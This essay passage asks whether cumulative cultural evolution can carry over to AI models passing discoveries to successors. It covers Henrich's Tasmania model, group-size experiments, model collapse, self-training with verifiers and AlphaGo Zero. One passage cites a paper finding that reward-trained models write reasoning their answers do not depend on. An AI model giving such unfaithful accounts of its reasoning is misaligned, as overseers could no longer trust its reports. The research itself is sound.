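Vaesen and colleagues also question whether people copy the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or followed the majority, population size had no effect on skill.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, says that these studies actually support two stages of learning. Children first learn from their parents, then copy someone else if they see that person doing better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich had already considered a model in his original paper in which people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then p times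 as large, but the break-even population stays the same.

That result holds only if children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much skill copying a parent as copying an expert, the full copying loss remains while the gain from choosing the best person shrinks to pβ ln N. With half of all learning from parents and the same spread of skill, the break-even population for α/β = 7 would rise from 616 to about 380,000. The model can therefore accommodate a large amount of parental teaching only if parents are much easier to copy accurately than experts.

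Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two linked larger populations to more complex culture, one in ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other in 45 small-scale food-producing groups. The other six did not, and four of them found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in 40 farming and herding groups, even after accounting for risk. The link seems more consistent among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, but it may arise because larger societies tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who spend more time practising a few difficult skills.

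Henrich and colleagues object that such studies count the wrong people. Their theory concerns everyone who shares information, and a band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may learn from thousands. The objection is fair, but it also weakens any favourable studies that relied on a census. Until someone measures who learns from whom, the archaeological and ethnographic evidence can't settle how much population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues saved their discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper and put more weight on laboratory experiments, where researchers can set the group size.

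### Laboratory tests

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving skills. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they showed 366 male students how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then had them play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups improved their tools more and were less likely to lose the skill of making the net.

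In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. They thought more of the large groups had ended up making only arrowheads than the behaviour of players in small groups would predict. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) estimated that a player working alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads at the end. If players acted independently, a group of n would lose the net with probability 0.8ⁿ. The table compares this prediction with what happened.

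| Group size | Groups making only arrowheads | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The match is close, although nobody played alone, so the 80% figure comes from the same data. It suggests that a large group was more likely to include someone who could still make a net simply because it had more players, and that group size did not affect individual players' skill. One such person is enough to preserve the skill if others can learn from them.

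Larger groups do not do better in every task, even when researchers control who takes part. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), people built paper planes over several generations, and the smaller populations improved the most.

Tessler and colleagues studied how people pass on knowledge through writing. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight "generations". Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game. After each game, the player could edit the written advice they had received and pass it to the next person. Players earned bonuses for their own results and their successor's. The first generation completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before.

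The typical message grew from two sentences to six over the eight generations. Players who did well changed the advice more than those who did badly, which helped the chains recover from poor players. Someone might fail the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, but good advice often survived, and the next player could finish the game.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached about the same level as the average lone player after about the same number of lives, so a chain of eight people with two lives each learned roughly as much as one person with sixteen. The experiment shows that a few written sentences can pass experience from one person to another with little loss. It does not show that a chain can learn what no individual could learn alone, which cumulative culture requires,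 but the games may have been too easy to reveal this.

### When too much contact hurts

A group can accumulate less knowledge when everyone sees everyone else's work, even if larger groups have a better best member to copy. Derex and Boyd (2016) found such a case in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two of the first 56 possible combinations produced a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of improvements, A or B. After three steps along either line, players could go further only by combining the third A ingredient with the third B ingredient.

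In half the groups, all six players saw one another's results after each of 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs that worked in isolation for the first 36 trials. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair.

None of the 12 fully connected groups found both ingredients they needed, while 7 of the 12 partly connected groups found both and then combined them. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members quickly copied whichever line of development was ahead, and starting again on the other line would have lowered their scores. The fully connected groups reached their best result after only 35 trials on average.

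Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress would depend on combining separate lines of development. Copying was easy, so isolated pairs had little risk of losing what they knew. In other researchers' earlier experiment, where players could jump directly to any solution, better-connected groups did better. In real populations, isolation produces variety but also raises the risk of losing knowledge. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) modelled this trade-off and found that populations accumulate the most culture when they are partly divided.

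Scientists can also settle too early on a wrong answer. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, so only the last two try it. Both get results slightly against it, which would happen 16% of the time in this example. If all four share these results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and since studying the old one reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not seen her colleague's result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

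Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Scientists who saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but took much longer. He also compared every possible network of six scientists. All of them succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of runs. The most reliable networks had few connections, while the fastest had many.

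This can happen, but it isn't a general rule. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried other values for the model's parameters and found that fewer connections helped only in a narrow range where the problem was especially hard. That range would include cases where misleading results are common because the two treatments are nearly equal.

Sharing conclusions without the evidence can be even worse. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first three people say red and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red, the fourth should still say red, because the earlier announcements outweigh that draw. Everyone after that may reason the same way, even if most of the marbles they draw between them are blue.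 Zollman concludes that whether more connections help depends on what the group is trying to learn.

### What premise 2 needs

The loop in premise 2 can lose knowledge as well as add it. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, people there kept learning from their elders, trying things and teaching their children for thousands of years while some of their skills disappeared. Even if he is wrong, his model shows that those steps alone do not guarantee progress. A population also has to copy accurately enough to keep most of what it knows, produce enough variation to find improvements, and recognise which results are worth copying. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups could easily recognise and copy higher-scoring results, but they ran out of variation.

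Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a loop that meets these conditions than for just any group of researchers who share their work. A larger population can help meet them, but it can't replace accurate copying. In Henrich's equation, if α falls below 0.577β, average skill rises even with one learner per generation.

Writing brings some knowledge closer to that point, as the video game advice did. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, or when the teacher does not know which details matter. Burke and Wills had eaten properly prepared nardoo cakes and knew which plant they came from, but did not know the steps that made the plant safe to live on.

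## Whether AI models can pass discoveries to their successors

A language model with frozen weights can pass on a discovery by writing it down for other copies to read, or its developers can train a new model on what it wrote. Premise 3 holds only if at least one of these methods works well enough for discoveries to build on each other. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that notes could never be enough, and he doubts that training on a model's own findings would work either.

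### Byrnes's sealed data centre

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean what happened to AlphaZero over a million games, or what happens to a person's brain over 20 years in a new career. The learning algorithm keeps making lasting changes to the network, adding new concepts as well as new facts. These changes can add up to a great deal, since AlphaZero started with random weights and became an expert. Such a learner can also work out things that nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks notes can't substitute for this, just as an excellent filing system wouldn't let a 15-year-old do the job of the 35-year-old expert they might become.

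Byrnes's thought experiment is based on a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing real human geniuses in a data centre for 100 years, with a virtual world to live in, and opening it to find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He then asks whether language models could do the same, and accepts that they might keep up with the geniuses for a minute. But suppose someone wrote a huge textbook on a science unlike anything in a model's training data, and put it in the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks the model could not understand the science well enough to criticise it or build on it. If so, longer context windows would not let sealed models match the geniuses, because after a few decades the models would need such a textbook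 just to start work.

Byrnes argues that imitating people who are learning would not, in practice, let a model keep learning as they do. In one example, a language-model-style network is trained to predict the moves of a different program, a deep Q network, as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million training steps. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play on. To keep improving as the deep Q network would, the imitator would have to compute how that network's weights would change over millions of further steps, without changing its own. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the deep Q network's learning algorithm and run it, but a real one can consider only what its fixed network can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out,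 and that a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

This is a good argument about imitation, but the conclusion about the data centre depends more on the claim about the textbook, which rests on Byrnes's own judgement. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against him. If its construction is as new as Moshkovitz thinks, an AI system presumably worked with an idea that was not in its training data. But one construction is much less than a textbook, and nobody seems to have run the experiment Byrnes describes.

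### What notes preserve

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues for using notes to pass on what a model learns. After each task, the model would write short memories that every later copy sees, and longer documentation that later copies can look up. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens (words or word fragments), a task needs half of that, and the model adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day. The memories would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes, shorten them and continue adding to them. The essay acknowledges that notes mainly supply information, and that gains in intelligence would have to come from the new model.

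Notes can leave out a lot of important information even when there is room for all of it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted Tessler and colleagues' experiment with chains of video game players. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Eight AI agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. A full statement of the rules fit within that limit, and agents that received one nearly always succeeded.

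For all six language models that Liu tested, a chain of eight generations learned less than a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything. The chains got about as far as the single agent did in two and a half to four lives. Liu then varied what the agents passed on. The table gives the results for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, in the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

| What the next player had to go on | Average score out of 5 |
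|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, as the same agent played on | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as an agent that had lived through it all. Most of the loss came from basing each summary on the last one. Across all the worlds, a rule that this model stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. A rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations, and a writer who doesn't yet know which ones matter leaves them out.

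Tessler and colleagues' human chains lost little by comparison, but this doesn't show that people write better notes. Liu changed the layout between lives, so players could not pass on a route, and many of the rules took more than one life to discover. AI populations can also keep a complete record of everyone's work, which human generations never could, but the record would be hard to read. If a million copies each wrote 100,000 tokens, it would be 100,000 times as long as a million-token context window.

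Agents can build on longer reports, at least over a few dozen steps. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had an AI system write 40 research papers in a row on getting better mathematical answers from a small language model, gpt-4o mini. Before each paper, the system read some of its earlier ones. The small model's score on a set of 500 problems rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, though its weights never changed. Some of this gain may be luck, because the system tried many methods on the same problems, but the best method also raised scores on other tests by an average of 3.3%. When three such systems shared their papers, they progressed faster but used more computing power.

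Station, a simulated research community, is the nearest thing so far to a sealed data centre. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents the main question from a recent machine-learning paper, but not its findings, and cut off their internet access. The agents chose their own directions, ran experiments, and published papers for one another to read. Over three such questions, they rediscovered an average of 62.7% of the original findings. Another research system, AI Scientist-v2, found at most 20.6% using the same underlying models, so the models' memory of the original papers can't fully explain the difference.

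The findings that Station's agents missed are more relevant to Byrnes's argument. Many of them required sustained work that built on earlier discoveries. In one task, the agents found signs that a game-playing program was making plans but did not discover that it planned both forwards from its position and backwards from its goal. They had only 300 turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether more turns would have helped.

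In other experiments, the results depended heavily on the agents and their surroundings. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and taught some of them to weaker agents that could not have invented them alone, like the four-year-olds who could copy a tripod but not think of one. Stronger agents did not need the help. *TerraLingua* (2026) found that agents in a simulated world built on one another's creations only under certain conditions, and that greater intelligence or creativity was not enough. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the best players of a giving game advised newcomers for ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those that ran on GPT-4o.

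### Training the next model

One commenter replied to Byrnes that humanity's growth over thousands of years came from each generation learning what it could and then training the next, which started from a better position, rather than from learning within one life. AI developers could do the same. They could run a million copies of one model for a week each, or about 19,000 years of experience in total, and include the results in the next model's training data.

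Byrnes sees little difference between training a successor in this way and training the same model further. Both would be continual learning by his definition, because the weights change. One obstacle is that new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that developers can limit this "catastrophic forgetting" by mixing old data with the new.

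Byrnes is more worried about errors. If a model thinks about a question, writes up its conclusions, and then trains on the write-up, it will also train on the conclusions it got wrong. Training would make the model more confident in those errors, which would lead it to further mistakes, and in the long run the model would get worse. Human mathematicians avoided this for centuries without software to check their proofs, but Byrnes doubts that language models could.

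Training a model on its own unselected output certainly doesn't help. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x, and let ∇ stand for the slope with respect to the model's weights. If the model trains on a very large number of its own samples, the average push on its weights is

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples gives an average update of zero, because the probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs always add up to 1. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, about 70% of its samples are correct, and training on them leaves its accuracy at 70% on average. Training on samples drawn at a lower temperature does change the model, but only by making its most common answers more common, whether or not they are right.

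To improve, the model needs outside information or a good way to select among its answers. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and a checker keeps 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 630 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so a model that learned to match this selection would be right about 91% of the time. Each round of selection and training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b, where a is the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer and b is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If the checker shares the model's misconceptions, b may be larger than a. With a at 50% and b at 60%, the model's accuracy would fall from 70% to about 48% in five rounds. Byrnes in effect predicts that models judging their own new ideas will too often keep wrong ones at a higher rate than correct ones.

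A chain of models can also lose knowledge by chance. If a model mentions a rare fact in one text out of 1,000, and its successor trains only on 1,000 of those texts, there is a 37% chance that the fact never appears in the successor's training data. Later models then cannot recover it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss, known as model collapse, by training each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits.

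Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the nth dataset makes up 1/n of the total and adds about 1/n² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the error stays below 1.65 times its original size. Keeping the old data prevents a decline but doesn't produce new knowledge.

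In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tested the effect of selection. Four small language models wrote solutions to mathematical problems, and a solution entered their shared memory only if all the other models approved it. The models then trained on the approved solutions and started another round. Their average score on four tests of mathematics and science rose from about 41.5% to 54.8%. Without the approval step, it fell to 37.8%, the decline Byrnes predicts. With approval, even the strongest model improved from 51.8% to 60.6%, though it had no better model in the group to copy. Larger models could already solve these standard problems, so the result doesn't show that such a group could judge ideas at the frontier of human knowledge.

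A new generation can also do better simply because it starts afresh. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained small networks by reinforcement learning to guess a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. Each new agent could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation, but it saw less of that agent over time and finally had to act alone. It received no reward for imitation, so it copied only as much as helped its own score.

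In one version, each generation began with random weights. On the digit task, the second generation beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations combined but had settled too early on what it learned first. In another version, agents kept the same weights throughout and built up knowledge only in their working memory. They also improved over the generations, but did worse if the expert they had watched during training was too accurate, apparently because they came to rely on it and explored less.

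So frozen weights don't rule out every kind of accumulation. But these agents passed on a longer list of digits or a shorter route, whereas Byrnes's argument is about new concepts. The experimenters also chose the best agent of each generation by its score, and scientific ideas would be much harder to score.

### Forethought's human-quality ceiling and paradigm tax

Even if selection keeps errors under control, a model's own discoveries may be harder for it to learn than human ones. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this problem for AI systems that do AI research. It examines whether a shortage of data would stop these systems from improving AI software faster and faster on roughly the same amount of hardware.

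Forethought identifies two main difficulties. The first is a "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or their existing work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Above the ceiling, developers have no experts to hire, so AI systems have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by designing problems whose solutions they can check. Forethought expects this to be possible but slower.

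The second difficulty is a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs as well as the original paper. A technique newly invented by an AI system has no such literature. People cope better because they need far less material to learn. According to Forethought, language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. AI systems could write the missing tutorials, but that takes computing power, and with current methods, training data written entirely by AI often work less well than data that include some human writing.

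Forethought nevertheless expects progress to keep accelerating, and would be surprised if these difficulties more than doubled the total time. It reasons that they lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If the first step would have taken four months and the second one month, a 50% delay makes them six months and a month and a half, so the second is still much faster.

That conclusion depends on how the handicap changes. In Forethought's example, the handicap would have to grow from 50% to 500% between the two steps to cancel the acceleration, because both steps would then take six months. If progress speeds up more gradually, a smaller increase is enough. The table assumes that, without any handicap, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 80% as long as the one before.

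| Handicap | First step | Fifth step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 4.9 months | 40 months |
| 50% at every step | 18 months | 7.4 months | 61 months |
| 50% at first, with step times then stretched by a further 30% at each step | 18 months | 21 months | 97 months |

In the last row, progress slows instead of accelerating, and the five steps take 2.4 times as long as they would with no handicap.

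The handicap may grow with each new technique. The first would probably resemble today's techniques, so human writing would still help. The fifth might build on four others that no human had written about, and fewer people could spot mistakes in the tutorials. Forethought is right that every new paradigm arrives without a literature, but some may be further from the existing literature than others.

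The handicap could also shrink. The paradigm tax disappears once AI systems can learn from as little material as people do, which Forethought expects to happen late in the process. Thousands of copies could also practise a new technique at once, quickly building up years of experience that no human could have with a recent invention. Forethought also considers a version in which improving data gets gradually harder up to the ceiling but no harder beyond it, so progress speeds up after passing it. A constant handicap is a reasonable middle guess, but the factor of two is much less certain than the claim that progress won't stop.

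One reader of Forethought's analysis questioned whether acceleration could begin before AI systems learn as efficiently as people, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Others doubt that the necessary data exist. In an earlier Transformer article, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed argues that much of what AI research requires is unwritten knowledge or depends on studies nobody has done. He expects many small delays to add up to several years. This objection is stronger for skills such as running a chip factory than for software research, where AI systems can try something and see whether it works.

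### Copying weights and teaching pupils

People are born knowing almost nothing of what their parents know, and spend about 20 years in education before they can do research. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, with every skill intact. In Henrich's model, this means the copying loss α is zero, so a population of AI models can't lose a skill the way Tasmanians may have lost the ability to make bone tools.

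But an exact copy of a model contains only what was in the weights at the end of training. Anything the model has discovered since then is in its notes, and the next model has to learn it by reading or through further training, with the losses that Liu and others have measured. The old weights may also be useless to a successor with a different network design, which then has to learn from data, as a pupil does. Some of the biggest advances may come with such changes in design.

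Exact copies also have less variety. Voting cancels out mistakes only when they are independent, so it can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Random sampling makes the copies try different things, but they still have the same training and many of the same blind spots. In Zhuang's experiment, a mixed group of models improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of more similar models.

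Human schooling produces variety almost by accident, since no two people have the same teachers, read the same books or misunderstand the same things. AI developers would have to create it deliberately by training models with different data, designs or starting weights. This costs far more than copying a single model, and most of the resulting models will be worse than the best one. A developer who ran only the best model would save money at first but might run out of variation, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did.

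## Evidence and checking in place of a teacher

Premise 1 is right that humanity had no superhuman teacher. The Yandruwandha could have taught Burke and Wills to prepare nardoo safely, but nobody alive in 1600 knew the shape of Mars's orbit, so Kepler had no one to learn it from. People could still test their ideas against the world, which gave them some of the correction a teacher would have provided.

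Suppose you want to open a safe with a four-digit code. A teacher would know the code and tell you. The lock is a verifier because it opens only for the right code. If you try codes at random without repeating any, you'll need about 5,000 attempts on average. Four worn keys on the keypad would be evidence. If the code uses each of those digits once, only 24 codes remain, and you'll need about a dozen attempts on average.

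Scientists at the frontier of human knowledge can gather evidence and check their answers, often with the same experiment. But they still have to propose the right answer before a check can confirm it, and to recognise what the evidence means.

### Kepler's eight arcminutes

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn estimates that Brahe's planetary positions were off by about 4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), making them more than twice as accurate as the best ancient ones.

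Kepler first tried to fit Mars with a model adapted from Ptolemy. In this model, Mars moves on a circle, with the Sun to one side of the centre and an empty point called the equant on the other. Seen from the equant, Mars turns through equal angles in equal times. The main choice is where to put the centre between the Sun and the equant. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) shows that Mars's directions from the Sun fit best with the centre five-eighths of the way to the equant, close to where Kepler put it. But the planet's apparent height above or below the plane of Earth's orbit depends on its distance, and the heights fit best with the centre halfway.

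No position of the centre fits both. We now know that Mars has an elliptical orbit, so we can calculate the size of the conflict. With the centre halfway, the predicted direction is wrong by up to about e²/4 radians, where e is the orbit's eccentricity. For Mars, e is about 0.093, which gives 7.4 arcminutes. Kepler found a discrepancy of eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width.

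The website Kepler's Discovery quotes Kepler's remark that Ptolemy did not claim to observe more accurately than 10 arcminutes. Kepler would have had little reason to doubt his own model if he had been using data like Ptolemy's, but Brahe's data was accurate enough that he could not ignore an error of eight arcminutes. He credited that error with leading to "the reformation of all of astronomy".

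Brahe's data ruled out the model but did not contain a replacement. Kepler had to decide to trust the observations over a theory that nearly worked. He also brought the idea that the Sun physically drives the planets, which made Mars's distance from the Sun important. He had to think of other shapes to try, and he tried an egg shape before settling on the ellipse, which is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long. The University of Illinois' *New Astronomy (1609)* puts the effort at almost ten years. The exact order of his steps is uncertain because his book is not a reliable record of them. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025) explains that the book reads like a diary of discovery, but historians have found that it is a carefully rewritten argument.

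Kepler wrongly thought a kind of magnetism moved the planets, but Scientific American notes that his ellipses worked for the other planets as well as Mars. The mistake did little harm because his laws gave exact predictions that any astronomer could check.

### How the Royal Navy lost a cure for scurvy

Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. According to Maciej Cegłowski's blog Idle Words (2010), sailors repeatedly discovered from 1497 onwards that citrus fruit cured it, and later explorers just as often forgot or ignored this. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared several remedies on pairs of sick sailors. BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* reports that the pair who ate citrus recovered dramatically within six days, when the fruit ran out, while the others got worse. After decades of further experiments and lobbying, the navy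 ordered lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service in 1799. Scurvy admissions at one naval hospital fell from 1,457 in 1780 to two between 1806 and 1810.

Later in the nineteenth century, the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes. Many doctors thought acid cured scurvy, and limes are more acidic. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and the navy destroyed most of it by exposing the juice to air and copper during processing. By then, steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so few people noticed that the juice gave little protection.

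In 1875 an Arctic expedition took lime juice, but its men still got scurvy. Neatorama's *the lost cure for scurvy* (2010) says that half the men in a sledging party were sick within five weeks, and that some who stayed on the ship and took their daily dose also fell ill. Some doctors concluded that scurvy was a form of food poisoning or an infection. The correct explanation would have sounded contrived at the time. *Rediscovering the cure for scurvy* quotes Cegłowski's point that, without the idea of vitamins, people would have had to believe in a trace substance present in fresh limes and bear kidneys but missing from lime juice prepared in a copper vessel.

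Researchers made faster progress on scurvy once they had a better way to check their ideas. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs can get scurvy, so they could test foods on the animals instead of on sailors at sea. Chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

Lind's trial was good evidence that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but it couldn't show which changes to the remedy would keep it effective. Doctors needed an explanation for that, and the one they had was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have a similar weakness, because it rewards whatever gets the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, found that rewarding correct answers did not ensure that models' answers depended on the reasoning they wrote out, or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. A model could therefore pass on a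 successful method with an explanation that had little to do with why it worked.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case of a machine surpassing human knowledge without a teacher comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In 2017 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game from its rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it worked.

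A neural network took in a position and produced a probability p for each possible move and a prediction v of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using p and v to decide which lines to explore. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, and produced improved probabilities π. When the game ended, the rules determined the result z, either a win (+1) or a loss (−1). Training then adjusted the network's weights to reduce

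(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discouraged very large weights. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. A better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle began again.

AlphaGo Zero had a teacher of a kind in its own search, which remained stronger than the network it trained. Even at the end of training, the largest version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

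AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing three games a day almost 4,500 years. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0.

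AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human sequences of corner moves, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

Most sciences lack several features that made AlphaGo Zero's success possible. The rules of Go are completely known, so a computer can simulate the game exactly and determine the winner of every game with little computation. AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so it won often enough to learn at every stage. The difficulty of an unsolved physics problem doesn't adjust to the learner's ability in this way. AlphaGo Zero also needed no new evidence, because the rules of Go determine which moves are best.

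*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* (If Anyone Builds It) accepts that science is much harder to learn from scratch than Go, but points out that in 1997 some people expected computers to need another hundred years to master Go.

### What a model can learn by checking its own answers

A model can learn from its own answers if it is better at recognising good ones than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after it has filtered them minus their accuracy before. In the earlier example, the checker's choices raised accuracy from 70% to 91%, a gap of 21 percentage points.

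Suppose you ask a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and it gives the right pair, 89 and 97, once in 50 attempts. If it samples 200 answers, multiplies each pair and keeps those that give 8,633, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass. Training on the answers that pass would make the model more likely to get it right the first time. This requires no new information, because the model can already multiply. But 200 guesses at the height of a mountain that nobody has measured are no more useful than one, because the model has nothing to check them against.

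Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement as "sharpening", in which the model shifts probability towards the answers it rates most highly. Processing data can't create new information, so they argue that self-improvement brings out "hidden knowledge" that the model has but can't easily use.

How much a model gains by filtering its own answers depends on the task. Song and colleagues found gains of less than one percentage point on trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the share solved by one family's largest model from 9% to 26%. The family's smaller models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check solutions reliably, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle. When Song and colleagues repeated the process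 on school mathematics, the gain from filtering almost disappeared after two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, they gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model trained on a discovery that overturned an old theory might likewise keep approving work based on the old theory.

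Self-training is riskier when it rewards a model's answers for agreement or confidence without checking them. Suppose a model's most common answer to a question is wrong and makes up 40% of its answers. If each round of training doubled the odds of that answer, it would make up about 96% after five rounds. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rewards and found that training first improved models and then made them worse, though small training sets avoided this collapse. A model that instead checked whether its own arithmetic expressions reached a target number kept improving, from just over 60% correct to over 80%.

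Even a perfect verifier can't help a model learn if every attempt fails. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them score 0, the average is also 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by using a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the model's limit. The share of problems that models could solve at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

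Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, also found that a teacher made a big difference. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions improved its results on 8 to 11 of 22 competition problems that it had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three kinds of self-training improved its results on none, one or two of these problems, even though one kind kept only answers that matched the known solutions. For the ten problems the model had never solved, the evidence was inconclusive. The paper also shows that such tests can easily mislead. When an unchanged model was tested twice, it seemed to have learned to solve 7 of the 25 problems it had failed the first time.

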